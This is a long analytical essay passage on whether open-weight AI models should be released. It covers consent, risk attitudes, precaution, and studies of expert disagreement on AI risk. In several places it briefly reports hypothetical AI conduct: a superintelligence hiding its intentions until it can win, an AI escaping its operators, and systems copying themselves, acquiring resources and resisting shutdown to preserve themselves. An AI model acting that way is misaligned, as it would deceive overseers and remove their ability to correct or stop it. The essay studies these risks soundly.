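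Some arguments against unchecked power don't rely on open weights. According to *All Watched Over* (2026), nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and the United States has lasted because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. The AI Now Institute, which criticizes the power of technology companies, wants people to focus less on whether ChatGPT is useful and more on OpenAI's "unaccountable power". Making OpenAI accountable would answer that complaint at least as directly as publishing its models' weights.

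For someone who values non-domination, open weights are a means to independence, and how much independence they add is a question of fact. It depends on who owns the computers, how easily customers can switch, and whether courts can restrain companies and officials. Two people could value non-domination equally and still put V at 2 and at 12, because only one of them trusts appeals and elections. Better evidence about those institutions might bring them closer to agreement, even though a forecast that abuse is unlikely would not.

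### Risks that other people never accepted

John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to pursue their own good "so long as we do not attempt to deprive others of theirs". A terrorist who uses an open model to make a virus clearly violates this condition, but a student who uses the same model for homework does not, and neither does the company that released it. The principle is harder to apply when almost everyone would use a freedom harmlessly but giving it to everyone is dangerous.

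Pettit answers that basic liberties must be "co-exercisable", meaning that each person can exercise them no matter how many others do the same. Everyone can hold an opinion at once, but not everyone can drive on whichever side of the road they like, so the law specifies one. Running a model that helps with homework passes this test, but running one that could guide any user through making a pandemic virus fails it, because one user could kill a great many people and so end their freedom. Pettit lets the law regulate activities that may jeopardize other people's liberties, but he objects to restricting liberties more than necessary. Whether people have a basic liberty to run a particular model therefore depends on how dangerous it is, so even an argument about rights needs an estimate of Δp.

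The ideal of non-domination can also support restricting open weights. If open weights let thousands of strangers start an epidemic whenever they chose, everyone would live at their mercy. Pettit counts even a mugger's temporary advantage as a form of control over the victim. The people a release endangers also have no way to contest it afterwards. A court can order Anthropic to restore a customer's account, but it can't make Moonshot recall K3 from everyone who has downloaded it.

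Many safety advocates would put the objection in terms of consent. A skydiver accepts the danger of skydiving, but someone killed by an engineered virus never agreed to the risk and could not have avoided it by refusing to use AI. On this view, it is wrong to risk other people's lives without their consent, even if the expected benefits outweigh the risk. Like Stallman's objection, this one is about how people should treat each other, and the economic benefits of open models do not answer it.

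In its strictest form, though, the principle forbids too much. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Most people accept driving because nearly everyone benefits from it, the risks are spread widely, and voters can change the speed limits. Open weights meet some of these conditions. Anyone may download K3, but a farmer without a computer would share the danger of an epidemic and might benefit little. No legislature decided whether Moonshot should release K3.

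No legislature decided whether Anthropic should train Fable either, and nobody asked the public whether a few companies should control the most capable models. The public has agreed to neither an added risk of epidemics nor an added risk of tyranny. The lack of consent is therefore a better argument for not building such models at all, as MIRI and Andrea Miotti want, than for building them and keeping them closed. It is an especially strong argument against open weights mainly because a release is permanent.

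The objection from consent also depends on forecasts, unlike Pettit's complaint. If a release added no risk, there would be nothing to consent to and the objection would disappear, whereas Pettit's complaint would still apply to a gatekeeper who had no chance of abusing his power. If the release added some risk, a person who held the consent principle strictly would keep objecting even as the estimates fell. A more moderate person would at some point accept the risk, much as people accept the risks that drivers impose on others.

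Future generations can't consent, vote or appeal, so people alive now decide for them. Safety advocates who give them great weight think a disaster that humanity never recovers from is far worse than one that kills millions but leaves the survivors able to rebuild. Some count the lives that would never begin as part of the loss. Others doubt that anyone can wrong people who never exist, but think we owe a safe and free world to those who will.

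Either view gives a reason to prevent permanent disasters, but neither settles which policy would prevent them. Most of the epidemics in the published forecasts would be terrible but not permanent. Extinction would be permanent, and an AI takeover or a dictatorship that used AI to secure its power might be too. Someone who cared about the distant future above all else could favour closed models to prevent extinction or open models to prevent dictatorship, depending on their forecasts.

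### The quarrel over "Frontier AI Regulation"

Howard's essay began as a review of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by researchers from AI companies and policy organisations. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, which a regulator might enforce through licences. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, and not open-source them until doing so seemed safe enough. If a developer could not control a severe risk, it would not deploy the model and would consider deleting it.

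The paper did consider the drawbacks. It proposed treating a capability as dangerous only if it significantly increased the risk compared with what people could already do without the model. It recommended fair procedures for deciding how risky a model is. It also recommended weighing the benefits of deployment, though in a footnote.

Howard wrote that licensing would give power to a few companies, a "huge, gaping problem" that the paper failed to address and that he had not seen mentioned anywhere. He compared the thinking behind such proposals to the counter-Enlightenment and to "elite panic", the tendency of elites to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster. He argued that only bombing data centres and monitoring every computer could deliver the safety the paper promised. Still, he thanked one of the paper's authors for generous help in strengthening the critique.

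In a later online exchange, one of the lead authors said that page 31 of the paper acknowledged each of Howard's main points. His first main publication in the field had been about the danger of too much centralized power, and several of his co-authors had written about it too. A commenter who sympathized with Howard replied that one mention on page 31 was probably not enough for someone who thought centralization was the main issue. The lead author agreed that the paper should have discussed centralization more, and said that Howard's essay had helped people think about the trade-offs. Part of the misunderstanding may have arisen because Howard had studied pre-release versions of the paper.

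Both men feared concentrated power. Howard took the paper's emphasis as a sign of willingness to sacrifice freedom for safety, but emphasis is poor evidence of what people value. An author who dreads a corrupt licensing board but thinks one unlikely may write the same short passage about the risk as an author who wouldn't much mind such a board. Emphasis also depends on the subject, so a paper about safety standards will mostly discuss safety, and an essay against licensing will mostly discuss its dangers.

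The lead author doubted that a longer discussion would have helped. He thought Howard was angry because Howard found it morally outrageous to require approval for AI development. The lead author shared the presumption in favour of open source but thought it should have exceptions, and he accused people like Howard of being attached to one method of distributing power without considering its limits. As evidence, he described a webinar where he and his colleagues asked Howard whether he would still want to open-source an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like voting. He said Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb.

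The question was a swap test, but Howard rejected the forecast instead of saying what he would do if it were true. People often refuse a hypothetical because they expect their opponents to treat an answer as a concession, so his refusal is weak evidence that he would want open release whatever the danger. His essay suggests otherwise, since in it he could accept licensing if AI stayed weak. But his refusal made it easy for the lead author to conclude that no forecast would change Howard's mind.

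Howard could have asked the reverse question, whether the lead author would still want licences if the big companies were certain to capture the licensing board. In the exchange, the lead author said there was a good case for some licensing despite the danger of centralization. He also said policy proposals should change as people learn more about the technology and about whether the public fears too much centralization or too little.

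## Whether any added risk of catastrophe is acceptable

The formula for a release decision multiplies the harm of a catastrophe by its probability and gives the result no special weight. Many people don't reason this way about small chances of enormous losses. They may give the worst outcomes extra weight, refuse any option whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, or take precautions against a grave threat without knowing the odds. Two people could therefore agree on how likely and how bad each outcome would be and still disagree about a release.

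### What 1,200 expected deaths a year means

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert expected more capable AI to raise the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, this increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. Some of that risk comes from closed models, but attributing all of it to open weights simplifies the arithmetic.

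The 1,200 deaths a year are an average. Almost every year would bring none, and an occasional year would bring 100,000 or more. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 3% to about 14%.

Comparing this with the benefits of AI requires putting a price on it. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt counts each pandemic death as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, to allow for wider economic damage. By that estimate, 1,200 deaths cost at most $12 billion a year, or about 0.01% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Open models could easily be worth more than that to their users, so someone who weighs costs against benefits could reasonably call the risk tolerable.

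But the smallest epidemic the survey covered was one that killed 100,000 people. Righetti's central figure for an epidemic started by a lone attacker was 2.5 million deaths, and Greenblatt puts COVID's toll at about 30 million.

| Deaths per epidemic | Added expected deaths a year | Cost a year | Share of world economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 | $1.2 billion to $12 billion | 0.001% to 0.01% |
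| 2.5 million | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 30 million | 360,000 | $360 billion to $3.6 trillion | 0.4% to 4% |

Greenblatt doubts that releasing a model's weights would add as much as 0.1% to 1% to the world economy compared with selling access to the same model. If he is right, the economic benefits might justify the risk for the smallest epidemics in the table but probably not for the largest, although the added probability is 1.2 percentage points in every row.

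The worst epidemics could account for more expected deaths than all the others combined. If one in a thousand epidemics killed all eight billion people alive, that would add 96,000 expected deaths a year, 80 times the original figure. If one in a million did, it would add only 96. Nobody has good evidence about which rate is closer to the truth, so two people who both accept the 1.5% could differ a thousandfold on this part of the calculation. They would still be disagreeing about a forecast. Whether to count the generations who would never be born is a value judgment, and counting them makes the loss larger still.

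### Same forecasts, opposite verdicts

The usual argument for going by expected deaths is that it saves the most lives in the long run. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts this argument for common accidents. If experts expect a seat belt law to cut a region's road deaths from 400 a year to 300, the law will almost certainly save about 100 people, because chance variation evens out over so many accidents.

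The argument is weaker for rare events. Hansson compares a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people with a 10% chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths, but nobody can know in advance that it will lead to fewer actual deaths. A government could apply the same rule to thousands of decisions, so that good and bad luck offset each other. Hansson replies that no number of other decisions could offset a nuclear war. They might offset an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, but not one that killed most of humanity.

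Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a rational choice depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as on probabilities and values. A cautious person gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, but still gives better outcomes some weight.

Suppose two officials both expect the annual chance of an epidemic to be 0.3% if they restrict a model and 1.5% if they allow its release. They agree that an epidemic would cost 1,000 units under either policy, and that release would bring 20 units in a year without one. (Everything here except the percentages is invented.)

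The first official chooses the option with the higher expected value. Release gives him a 98.5% chance of gaining 20 and a 1.5% chance of losing 1,000, for an expected value of 4.7. Restriction has an expected value of −3, so he favours release.

The second official weights the better outcome by the square of its probability, one simple version of Buchak's method, and gives the remaining weight to the epidemic. Since 0.985 squared is about 0.970, the epidemic gets a weight of 2.98% under release, nearly double its probability. Under restriction it gets 0.6%. Release now comes to −10.4 and restriction to −6, so she favours restriction.

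Two colleagues with the same forecasts could use other decision rules. One might refuse any policy with more than a 1% annual chance of an epidemic, while the other follows maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Rule | Release | Restriction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4.7 | −3 | Release |
| Extra weight on the worse outcome | −10.4 | −6 | Restrict |
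| Limit of 1% a year | 1.5% | 0.3% | Restrict |
| Maximin | −1,000 | −1,000 | Tie |

Maximin does not favour either policy here because an epidemic is possible under both. Worst-case thinking favours restriction only if release makes the worst case worse, though people often assume that it always favours restriction. The cautious official would change her mind if release brought 25 units instead of 20, but no benefit would change the mind of the official with the 1% limit.

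The swap test would classify the first two officials' disagreement as one about values, since their probabilities are the same. Yet neither cares more than the other about liberty or deaths. Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable, and she sees "little hope of converging" on one. She tentatively thinks a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. The cautious official, who cares three times as much, is within that limit. Buchak thinks maximin goes too far because it ignores the good outcomes entirely.

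Buchak also argues that people who choose for strangers should assume the strangers are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. A carpool driver who finds the back seat belts broken should ask his passengers before driving them, but he can fix the belts without asking, even if that makes them late. This seems to support restricting open models, since a developer that releases one takes a risk for everyone. However, Buchak's case concerns future people facing climate change, whose attitudes to risk nobody can discover. An epidemic in 2028 would mostly hurt people alive today. Governments can ask them how much risk they would accept, and restriction would burden them too.

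### Setting a limit in advance

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard process in which an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses particular dangers. Britain's nuclear regulators, for example, generally treat an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. By these limits, 1,200 expected deaths a year across the world's population, or about 1 in 7 million people, would be broadly acceptable. Even 360,000, or about 1 in 22,000, would be below the level treated as unacceptable.

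A limit on the chance of the disaster itself would be much harder to meet. Few people would let a power station open if it had a 1.5% chance each year of killing 100,000 people. Anyone who wants a fixed limit therefore has to decide what it applies to, and that choice could determine whether a release is allowed.

AI developers rarely commit to either kind. They mostly use capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before stricter safeguards apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in 2024, allow this. The paper accepts that estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions, but argues that they are still needed even when developers test a model's abilities.

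*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level but had not defined "acceptable". Under the paper's criteria, a company should state a maximum probability and severity. According to the paper, a company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it states one. Without a stated figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company that releases a model thinks the danger is lower than its critics do or is more willing to accept it.

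*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests an international agreement not to release the weights of any model equivalent to an expert virologist. It is more lenient about closed models, for which it recommends several layers of protection instead of "airtight safety guarantees", and it considers it implausible to make companies secure against a superpower's spies. Accepting the risk that China steals a model while refusing to publish that model is consistent only if one expects terrorists with the weights to be much more dangerous than a rival government with them.

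### Precaution, and against which disaster

Precautionary principles call for action against a serious threat before there is proof of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio version would let a government restrict open weights before anyone had measured their effect on bioterrorism, provided the restriction was cost-effective. If the Wingspread version covered AI, Moonshot would have had to show that K3 was safe before releasing it.

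Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. He thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

His criticism applies well to open weights. The precautionary principle supports keeping a capable model closed to prevent an engineered pandemic, but it also supports releasing the model so that no ruler has sole control of it and can use it to make a dictatorship permanent. Both disasters are serious, uncertain and possibly irreversible. Anyone who invokes the principle against only one of them relies on an unstated judgment about which is more likely or worse.

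Sunstein blames the oversight partly on loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. People judge losses against what they are used to, so a programmer who has built a business on downloaded models will see a restriction as taking something away, while an official used to closed models may see each release as a new danger.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes a narrower principle. Maximin is a poor general rule, as the encyclopedia shows with a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on events, and one worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 8 extra units to avoid losing 1. Gardiner would use it only under four conditions:

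- People can't know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

The first condition arguably holds, because no trial has measured how much risk open weights add. The two sides disagree about the second. A safety advocate may care little about cheaper software compared with preventing a pandemic, but an open-source proponent cares a great deal about independence from a few companies. The third requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable, but restricting open weights doesn't guarantee freedom from epidemics or tyranny. Gardiner's principle therefore can't settle the argument over open weights until people have settled much of it by other means. He says something similar about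 climate change, where he thinks people disagree about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and doubts that his principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, saying that practices in navigation fit them better.

The fourth condition excludes fanciful disasters. Hopster reports that one defender of precaution calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". The condition might favour the safety side, whose forecasts have more evidence behind them, but they may have more evidence only because epidemics are easier to study than dictatorships.

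Safety advocates have a better reply, which is that nobody can undo a release. If officials keep a model closed for a year and the danger turns out to be small, they can still allow its release then. This is a good argument for delay, but it depends on a forecast that whoever controls AI in the meantime will give up that control. Someone who expects them to keep it will think the restriction could be just as permanent as a release.

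*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes two motives for precaution. Some people distrust the probabilities and so assume unfavourable ones, while others accept the probabilities but give bad outcomes extra weight. Buchak thinks the second is the better basis for precaution. A reliable study showing that open weights add little risk should reassure someone who only distrusted the estimates. The cautious official in the example already trusted them, so she would relax only if they fell.

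### Whether no added risk is acceptable

Some people would refuse to weigh any of this because they think no added risk of catastrophe is tolerable. Taken literally, that view rules out closed models too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.4% even with closed weights and the other precautions, 0.1 percentage points above the baseline. That increase would mean 100 expected deaths a year for a catastrophe of the minimum size. This is far fewer than 1,200, but anyone who accepts it has a limit above zero and should be willing to say roughly what that limit is.

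A rule against any added risk of catastrophe also forbids restricting AI models if restriction adds any risk of permanent tyranny. Only a halt to developing those models comes close to satisfying the rule, and even a halt would need an authority strong enough to enforce it.

Hansson explains why a strict rule is hard to defend even for people who reason from rights. He starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by others, which would forbid driving if it had no exceptions, as would a strict requirement of consent. Exempting risks below some probability would avoid this, but theories of rights offer no way to choose the threshold. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has never set a minimum harm, so it can hardly supply a minimum probability.

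Hansson therefore asks what could override the right. He rejects a larger total benefit as sufficient, because that standard would let some people gain by endangering others. He considers requiring that the benefit to each person exposed outweigh their risk, but this would still stop most traffic. His preliminary answer is that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

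This rule creates problems for both sides. Someone who gets nothing from open models could object to being exposed to the risk of an epidemic, even if the world benefited on balance. A closed model that added a smaller risk might also fail the test if most of the gains went to one company's owners. Hansson's rule sets no maximum probability, so people who accept it could still disagree about whether 1.5% a year is too high.

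### Waiting for a smaller disaster

In August 2026 Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that safety advocates don't need to win this argument now, because people will probably come round to their side after something goes wrong. His argument depends on the view that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, for which he cites 9/11, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face. He thinks campaigning for restrictions before anything has gone wrong uses up goodwill and usually fails, so it is worth doing only when waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

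In his view, an AI takeover meets that test because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win, and preparing might take years of research. Hacking doesn't meet it because, although criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

He finds bioterrorism scarier, but he expects a warning there too. The median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that once an AI-assisted anthrax mailing has killed two people, the government will "go into panic mode and ban everything".

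Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attacks while AI is only modestly helpful. The first attack might then be enormous. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm people anyway.

Alexander's answer depends heavily on how often people attempt attacks. Suppose AI takes two years to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. If attempts come at random, once every five years on average, there is about a 67% chance that nobody tries in those two years. If they average two a year, the chance is below 2%. His answer therefore works only if AI greatly increases the number of attempts early.

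His evidence about past attacks is also less reassuring than it seems. A median of zero shows that the typical attack fails, but most of the expected deaths come from the rare exceptions. There may also be no small outbreak to serve as a warning, since a contagious virus can either die out unnoticed or infect millions. Even if there were a warning, the authorities might not recognise it, because an attacker who used a downloaded model would leave no record with the model's developer.

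The bigger problem is that a ban can't recall models already in circulation. Waiting works only if the models released before the first attack are too weak to enable a catastrophic one. Otherwise, a ban would stop the danger from growing but leave it in place. Hacking incidents could prompt an earlier ban, which may be the best reason to think Alexander's plan would work.

His political forecast is plausible but has at least one recent exception. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable over a jailbreak, apparently before anyone had used it to do harm. An administration already fighting a company may be unusually willing to act early, so the case doesn't show that early restrictions on open models would succeed.

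Nearly all of Alexander's argument consists of forecasts that small attacks will precede large ones, that governments will respond to the small ones in time, and that campaigning sooner would fail. He makes a value judgment when he accepts "billion-dollar hacks or anthrax deaths" as a consequence of waiting, which he realises sounds callous. He also thinks the benefits of open weights are large enough that their defenders deserve a chance to show they can prevent even a small disaster. Someone could believe all his forecasts and still refuse to let the first victims serve as a warning, though refusing would not save those victims if he is right that early campaigning would fail.

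## What studies show about the sources of disagreement over AI

A careful reader can separate the forecasts in Alexander's argument from the value judgments, but doing this by hand for hundreds of people would be impractical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to do it for guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where long interviews often turn to the dangers of AI. Their study, like most of the other direct evidence, concerns AI risk in general rather than open weights.

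### What podcast guests disagree about

The interviews ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, then independently broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model, from OpenAI, compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim (what leads to what), a definition or an evaluation (what is good or bad).

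Koçak and her co-authors then paired every optimistic conclusion about a topic with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. This produced 9,182 pairs on existential risk. For each pair, the models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, looked for the premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a root if it would remain even after the speakers had settled their other differences.

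One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee lasting control of a superintelligent system. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards along the way, while Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves. In the models' analysis, this difference was a root of the disagreement, and the dispute over whether guardrails can work followed from it. The other roots were whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures means much for a disaster that allows no second chance.

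Averaged over all the disagreeing pairs on existential risk, the results were:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The guests cited plenty of facts but seldom disputed each other's. They disagreed mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and less about values than you would expect from their premises. The rest of their disagreements were about definitions.

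The debate about jobs was similar, with forecasts making up 47.8% of root disagreements and values 6.7%. In the debate about AI and human relationships, values accounted for about a third of disagreements. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes an AI companion, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute any measurements but objected to AI replacing human company, which he considers preferable. The sample for this debate was too small to show that values were more contentious than their share of the premises would predict. But the Kuyda example shows that the method can detect a conflict of values when the speakers make it fairly plain.

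### Whether the method undercounts values

Speakers often don't state their values. Across all the interviews, the models classified 42.5% of value premises as unstated, the highest share for any type of premise, compared with about 9% of factual premises. A guest who thinks freedom matters more than safety may never say so, and a reader of the transcript could mistake his silence for agreement.

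Koçak and colleagues give two answers to this. First, their models fill in unstated premises on the assumption that the speaker meant to make a coherent argument. For example, the investor Ray Dalio called for an emergency plan to deal with automation even though he thought it beneficial on average. The models attributed to him the view that harm to many people can justify emergency action even when the average person gains. They counted this as a root disagreement with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was not worried about the transition.

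This answer works well for values an argument depends on, but it doesn't cover how heavily people weigh one value against another. The method counts a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing. "A pandemic would be terrible" and "a dictatorship would be terrible" are compatible, so two people who believed both would show no conflict of values, even if one thought the pandemic would be ten times worse and the other thought the dictatorship would be. In a decision about open weights, that difference could determine both people's verdicts.

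The percentages are also based on counts of contradictions, so they don't measure how much each one matters. Two speakers might disagree about nine causal claims and one value, and the value might be the only reason they reach different conclusions. The swap test could show whether this is the case.

Some of the labels are debatable too. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments about existential risk as untestable and said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models paired him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described how an AI might escape its operators, and labelled whether such arguments can be tested as a factual root of their disagreement. But the two men may also disagree about how much proof anyone needs before taking a threat seriously, which is partly a matter of values.

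Two doctoral students checked the models' work and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation, which is reassuring about how the models extracted premises. However, the students worked from the models' summaries rather than the original interviews, so they could not notice a value that the models had left out of the summaries. They also did not check the later step of finding and labelling contradictions.

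The study's choice of topics matters more than any of this. People naturally support a conclusion about what will happen, such as "the risks are overstated", with forecasts and causal claims, whereas a conclusion about what someone should do, such as "Moonshot should not have released K3", needs at least one value premise. The interviews contained 138 conclusions about corporate and state power, 101 of them pessimistic, and 157 about regulation. These are closer to the dispute over open weights, but Koçak and colleagues did not analyse the disagreements about them.

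Their second answer is that people who spent months talking directly to each other to find the sources of their disagreement reached the same result.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues organised it for the institute in April and May 2023.

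Twenty-two people took part in the study. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists who were more worried. Some of this second group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls with someone from the other group every two weeks. On the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before they looked together for the points their disagreement depended on.

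The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were paying more attention than these participants had expected.

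The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding does not explain why views moved so little.

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

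Even resolving this crux would not bring the groups close together. The report calls two of the participants Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers found such a system, Blake's estimate would rise only to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, which would widen the gap. If testers found nothing by 2030, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly move. Both thought testers were more likely to find nothing, so learning the answer would narrow the gap on average, but only by about 5%. Most of that would come from Yael becoming less worried rather than Blake becoming more worried.

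Learning the answer to another question would probably increase the disagreement. The question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. All eight concerned participants who answered would worry less if that happened, but most of the sceptics would not change their estimates. One sceptic explained that the researchers thought so differently from him that he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

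### What the participants said divided them

The written arguments were mostly about four forecasts: how soon AI would far surpass people, how likely it was to develop goals that would lead it to kill everyone, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

More general habits of thought lay behind these differences. Many sceptics assumed that the world changes slowly and thought a long series of things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, while many concerned participants thought a long series of things would have to go right for it to survive. The concerned participants pointed out that other species have often gone extinct after humans arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

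In one call, Blake said that events seldom unfold as theories predict, because the world is too complicated. His opponent, whom the report calls Wesley, asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley wondered why, if nobody can predict the outcome, anyone should assume that nearly all the outcomes are good. They did not settle this, and Wesley thought most of their disagreements could not be turned into forecasting questions with a clear answer.

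The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people very unhappy within the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance. The concerned participants expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

Koçak and colleagues cite this study as evidence that disagreements about AI risk are not mainly moral. But the organisers chose participants because their forecasts differed, then asked them for more forecasts. They did not set out to learn whether participants would restrict a model or what they would sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. The study shows that thoughtful people can make very different forecasts and keep them after weeks of discussion, but it provides little evidence about whether those people have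 the same values.

A few of the sceptics' comments suggest how their forecasts relate to policy. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another said that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Both figures are above that person's break-even probability, so raising the forecast from 1% to 25% would not change the policy that person favours. A large gap between two people's forecasts therefore does not show that the gap is why they disagree about policy.

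Opponents in other fields also tend to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike those scholars, who could design studies together, the AI forecasters could not run an experiment to see what happens by 2100.

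A few smaller questions have since been resolved. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about the speed of progress, though they also underestimated it. But it doesn't undermine most of the sceptics' case, because the median sceptic already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, but doubted that such systems would wipe out humanity.

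### Whether the unworried have heard the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) suggests that AI experts disagree because many of them don't know the safety literature. He surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that may try to preserve itself and gain control.

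People who saw AI as a tool knew less about safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among respondents who knew of scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

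Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but his figures could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

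Field also tested whether reading about the subject changes people's beliefs. He gave each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and the fourth an ordinary news story about AI. None had a statistically significant effect. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read may be too short to change anyone's mind. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence, because its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. Not knowing the arguments may explain why some engineers are unworried, but it doesn't explain why these sceptics were.

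Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the responses show that beliefs about risk can be only loosely connected to opinions about what to do. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

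### What the polls on open weights leave out

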